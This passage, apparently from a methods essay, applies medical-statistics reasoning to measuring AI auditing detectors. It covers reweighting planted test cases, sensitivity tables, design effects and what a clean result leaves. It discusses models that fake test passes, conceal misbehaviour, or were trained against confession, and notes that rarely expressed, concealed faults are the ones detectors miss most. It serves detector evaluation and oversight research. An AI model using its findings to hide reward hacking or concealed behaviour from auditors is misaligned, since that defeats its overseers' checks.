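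Reweighting corrects the proportions of the strata but keeps the sensitivity the trial measured in each one, so it is valid only if planted and natural cases in the same stratum are equally detectable. If planting leaves a trace that natural problems lack, the company's 30% is too high. If planting damages the models in a way that hides the behaviour, the figure may be too low. Finer strata won't help if every planted model has the trace, because no stratum will contain test models without it.

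Steingrimsson and colleagues make a related assumption, that people with the same recorded characteristics are equally likely to develop cancer in the trials and in the target population. Their assumption is about the disease rather than the test result, because their formula's prediction depends only on those characteristics. They suggest two ways of probing it that also apply to detectors.

One check is to estimate the rate for the target population separately from each study. If the estimates differ by more than chance, at least one assumption is wrong, although the data can't show which. Agreement doesn't prove the assumptions right, because all the studies could share a fault. An evaluator testing a detector can calculate a reweighted rate from each planting method and compare them. Szablewski's models would fail this check, since activation oracles did much better on the directly trained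 models than on the students.

The other approach is to assume a particular size of error and see how much the answer changes. Steingrimsson and colleagues do this by multiplying the odds of disease by a chosen factor. The table does the same with the odds of detection in all three of the company's strata.

| Odds of detecting a natural case, relative to a planted one | Frequent and open | Occasional | Rare and concealed | Target mix |
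|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 75% | 25% | 4% | 17% |
| Half | 82% | 33% | 5% | 21% |
| Equal | 90% | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Double | 95% | 67% | 18% | 40% |
| Triple | 96% | 75% | 25% | 47% |

A factor of three is plausible. In Mahmud's trial on chip designs, the odds of detection were 3.2 times as high for planted bugs as for a model's own mistakes. But that figure comes from a very different task, and the factor could vary between strata. The company should use the table to see how much the result depends on the assumption. If it would buy the detector at a detection rate of 30% but not 17%, it needs evidence about natural problems before it decides.

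### Problems that no test case represents

Some strata in the target mix may have no test cases. Steingrimsson and colleagues avoided this problem by restricting their target population to people who could have joined one of the trials, which meant people aged 55 to 74 who had smoked heavily and either still smoked or had quit within the past 15 years. An evaluator can likewise restrict the target mix to problems that have test cases and state which problems the detection rate covers. But a company can't choose which problems its models will have, so they may have some that the rate doesn't cover.

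It can still calculate limits. Let m be the share of the target mix that no test case represents, and let S be the sensitivity on the rest. The detector might find none of the unrepresented problems or all of them, so

(1 − m)S ≤ overall sensitivity ≤ (1 − m)S + m

If 40% of the target mix is unrepresented and sensitivity on the rest is 50%, overall sensitivity lies between 30% and 70%. The width of that range always equals the unrepresented share. Testing more cases of the kinds already in the trial doesn't narrow it, but testing even a few cases of a missing kind can.

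In the coding example, the strata left out models that fake passes often and disguise them well. If the company thinks such models make up 20% of its target mix, and the other 80% is divided as before, its estimated detection rate of 30% becomes a range of 24% to 44%. It might assume that the detector does no better on the missing kind than on the others, which would lower the upper limit to 30%. This assumption seems reasonable for a detector that reads code, because the disguise should make fake passes harder to detect. It is more doubtful for one that reads activations, since frequent cheating might leave a strong signal however well the model disguises the result.

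### How many cases the trial really had

The intervals so far treat each test model as a separate case, but a trial often has far fewer separate cases than results. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues ran each set of tools 896 times, 64 times on each of 14 behaviours. If a tool is bad at revealing deference, it will probably do badly in most of the 64 runs on that behaviour.

Survey statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a study of the cultural values language models express, applies to model evaluations:

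design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of runs per behaviour, and ρ is the correlation between runs on the same behaviour. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the effective number of independent cases. If ρ were 0.5 in AuditBench, the design effect would be 32.5, and the 896 runs would be equivalent to about 28 independent ones. If runs on the same behaviour always gave the same result, the 896 runs would be equivalent to 14.

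Ignoring this makes a result look much more certain than it is. On a reading test where many questions share a passage, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the standard error tripled once he accounted for the grouping. He also shows why repeating questions soon stops helping. If the questions range evenly from impossible to certain, asking each one four times instead of once halves the variance of the average score, but no amount of repetition removes more than two-thirds of it. The rest comes from which questions happened to be in the test. Repeated runs can show how reliably a detector finds a particular behaviour, but they can't replace testing it on more behaviours.

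One remedy is to recalculate the detection rate many times, each time drawing whole behaviours at random with all their runs. The software library *evalci* (2026) does this for groups of related questions. Fourteen behaviours are too few for this method to work well. According to *GYROval*, the usual minimum for such corrections is about 50 groups, and with 11 to 20, a significance test meant to have a 5% false positive rate has a rate of 8% to 12%.

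The textbook standard error of a proportion, √(s(1 − s) ÷ n), is also misleading when a detector finds every case, because it is then zero however few cases there were. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends other methods for trials with fewer than a few hundred cases, including Bayesian models that can allow for grouped cases.

Suppose a detector finds all of 14 independent behaviours. If its true sensitivity were 80.7%, it would do this 5% of the time, because 0.807¹⁴ = 0.05. The upper 95% confidence limit on its miss rate is therefore about 19%. The simple Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend gives 18%, if every sensitivity was equally plausible beforehand. To bring the limit down to 5%, the detector would have to find 59 independent behaviours without a miss.

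The 19% applies only to behaviours like the 14 tested. If all of them were frequent and open, they would represent a tenth of the company's target mix, and the result would guarantee finding only about 8% of that mix. Fourteen behaviours planted by the same method may also be less independent than they look.

### What a clean result leaves

A company that gets a clean result wants to know how likely its model is to still have a problem. That probability depends on the detection rate, the specificity, and how likely a problem was before the inspection.

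If 200 of 1,000 models have the problem, a detector with a specificity of 95% passes 760 of the 800 clean models. At the vendor's sensitivity figure of 74%, it also passes 52 of the 200 faulty models, so 52 of the 812 models that pass, or 6.4%, are faulty. At the reweighted figure of 30%, it passes 140 faulty models, so 140 of the 900 that pass, or 15.6%, are faulty. A clean result therefore lowers the chance of a problem from 20% by about two-thirds at the vendor's figure, but by less than a quarter at the reweighted figure.

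| Chance of a problem beforehand | After a clean result, sensitivity 74% | Sensitivity 30% | Sensitivity 17% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4% | 3.7% | 4.4% |
| 20% | 6.4% | 15.6% | 17.9% |
| 50% | 21.5% | 42.4% | 46.6% |

The company can also start from the chance it wants to reach and calculate the sensitivity it needs. To get from a 20% chance to 5%, it needs a detector with 80% sensitivity on its own target mix, and to get to 1% it needs 96%.

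Doctors make the same calculation when they combine a published sensitivity and specificity with how common a disease is among their own patients. *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (2025) calls this "transportation by accuracy", because it assumes that both figures stay the same in the new population. Spectrum bias occurs when that assumption fails. Reweighting fixes part of the problem for sensitivity, but the company also needs to check specificity. A detector that flags 30% of both faulty and clean models has no value, because a clean result would leave the chance of a fault at 20%.

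The faults that remain after a clean result are also harder to find than the ones the company started with. Of the 140 faulty models that pass at 30% sensitivity, 2 fake passes frequently and openly, 30 do so occasionally, and 108 do so rarely and conceal it. The last group was 60% of the faults before the inspection and is 77% afterwards, so a second detector that is also weak on that group would add little. Clean results from two detectors with these rates would lower the chance of a problem to 12% if their errors were independent, but would leave it at 15.6% if the second always agreed with the first.

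Tuberculosis surveys suggest that real tests usually fall between these extremes. In data that Kendall and colleagues cite, 42% of people with the disease had symptoms and 41% had bacteria visible under a microscope. If the two signs were independent, 66% of cases would have had at least one of them, but the actual figure was 61%.

### When a failure is worth more than a success

Kohn's rule is that a poor result on easy cases is more trustworthy than a good one. It applies if the planted cases are at least as easy for the detector as the natural ones, because the measured rate is then an upper limit on the rate for natural problems. Apart from sampling error, a detector that finds 20% of the planted cases will find at most 20% of the natural problems, while one that finds 95% might find anywhere from none to 95% of them.

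A miss on an easy planted case can be much stronger evidence about a detector than a success. Suppose a useful detector finds 95% of these cases and a poor one finds 70%. A miss is six times as likely from the poor detector (30% against 5%), so one miss multiplies the odds that the detector is poor by six. A success is only about 1.4 times as likely from the useful detector (95% against 70%). A developer could therefore reject a bad method after a few easy cases, but would need many successes to gain much confidence in a good one.

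The argument reverses when the cases are hard. Suppose a useful detector finds 30% of them and a poor one finds 5%. A success then multiplies the odds that the detector being tested is useful by six, while a miss divides those odds by only about 1.4. So a developer needs to know how hard the cases are before rejecting a method.

AuditBench shows how hard it can be to tell whether planted behaviours are easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow fine-tuning may have made the behaviours easier to find, while the training against confession made them harder. If the KTO models are still easier than natural cases, the white-box tools' poor results on them count against those tools. If they are harder than a natural problem that no one had tried to hide, the tools could still be useful for such problems. Any damage to the models from planting the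 behaviours raises the same doubt.

The investigator can also cause a missed detection. Batch text completion reliably revealed certain behaviours in document-trained models, but the agent found them in only about 15% of runs when it had the simple version of the same tool. The technique worked easily on these cases, but the agent seldom used it. Someone who saw only the 15% figure might have abandoned a good method.

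When a detector misses a planted behaviour, one way to check whether the case was easy is to plant the same behaviour more strongly and run the detector again. If the detector still finds nothing when the model shows the behaviour in almost every reply and is otherwise undamaged, the failure counts heavily against the detector. If it finds the behaviour at the higher strength, the original case was faint and its result belongs in a harder stratum.

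### What a report of a detection rate should state

A report on an AI detector should state:

- which models and problems the detector is meant for, with the target mix and at least one alternative to it
- how the researchers planted each behaviour, its expression rate, and any training to conceal it
- which test models they left out, and why
- the number of behaviours, models and runs in each stratum, with the result for each model so that readers can reweight them
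- what counted as a detection, including how many guesses the investigator had
- what the clean models were, how often the detector flagged them, and whether the researchers fixed the cut-off before seeing the results
- what access the detector needed, such as an earlier version of the model
- the rate for the target mix, with an interval that treats repeated runs on one behaviour as related
- how far that rate would move if natural cases were harder or easier to detect than planted ones
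- what share of the target mix had no test cases, and the limits that follow from it
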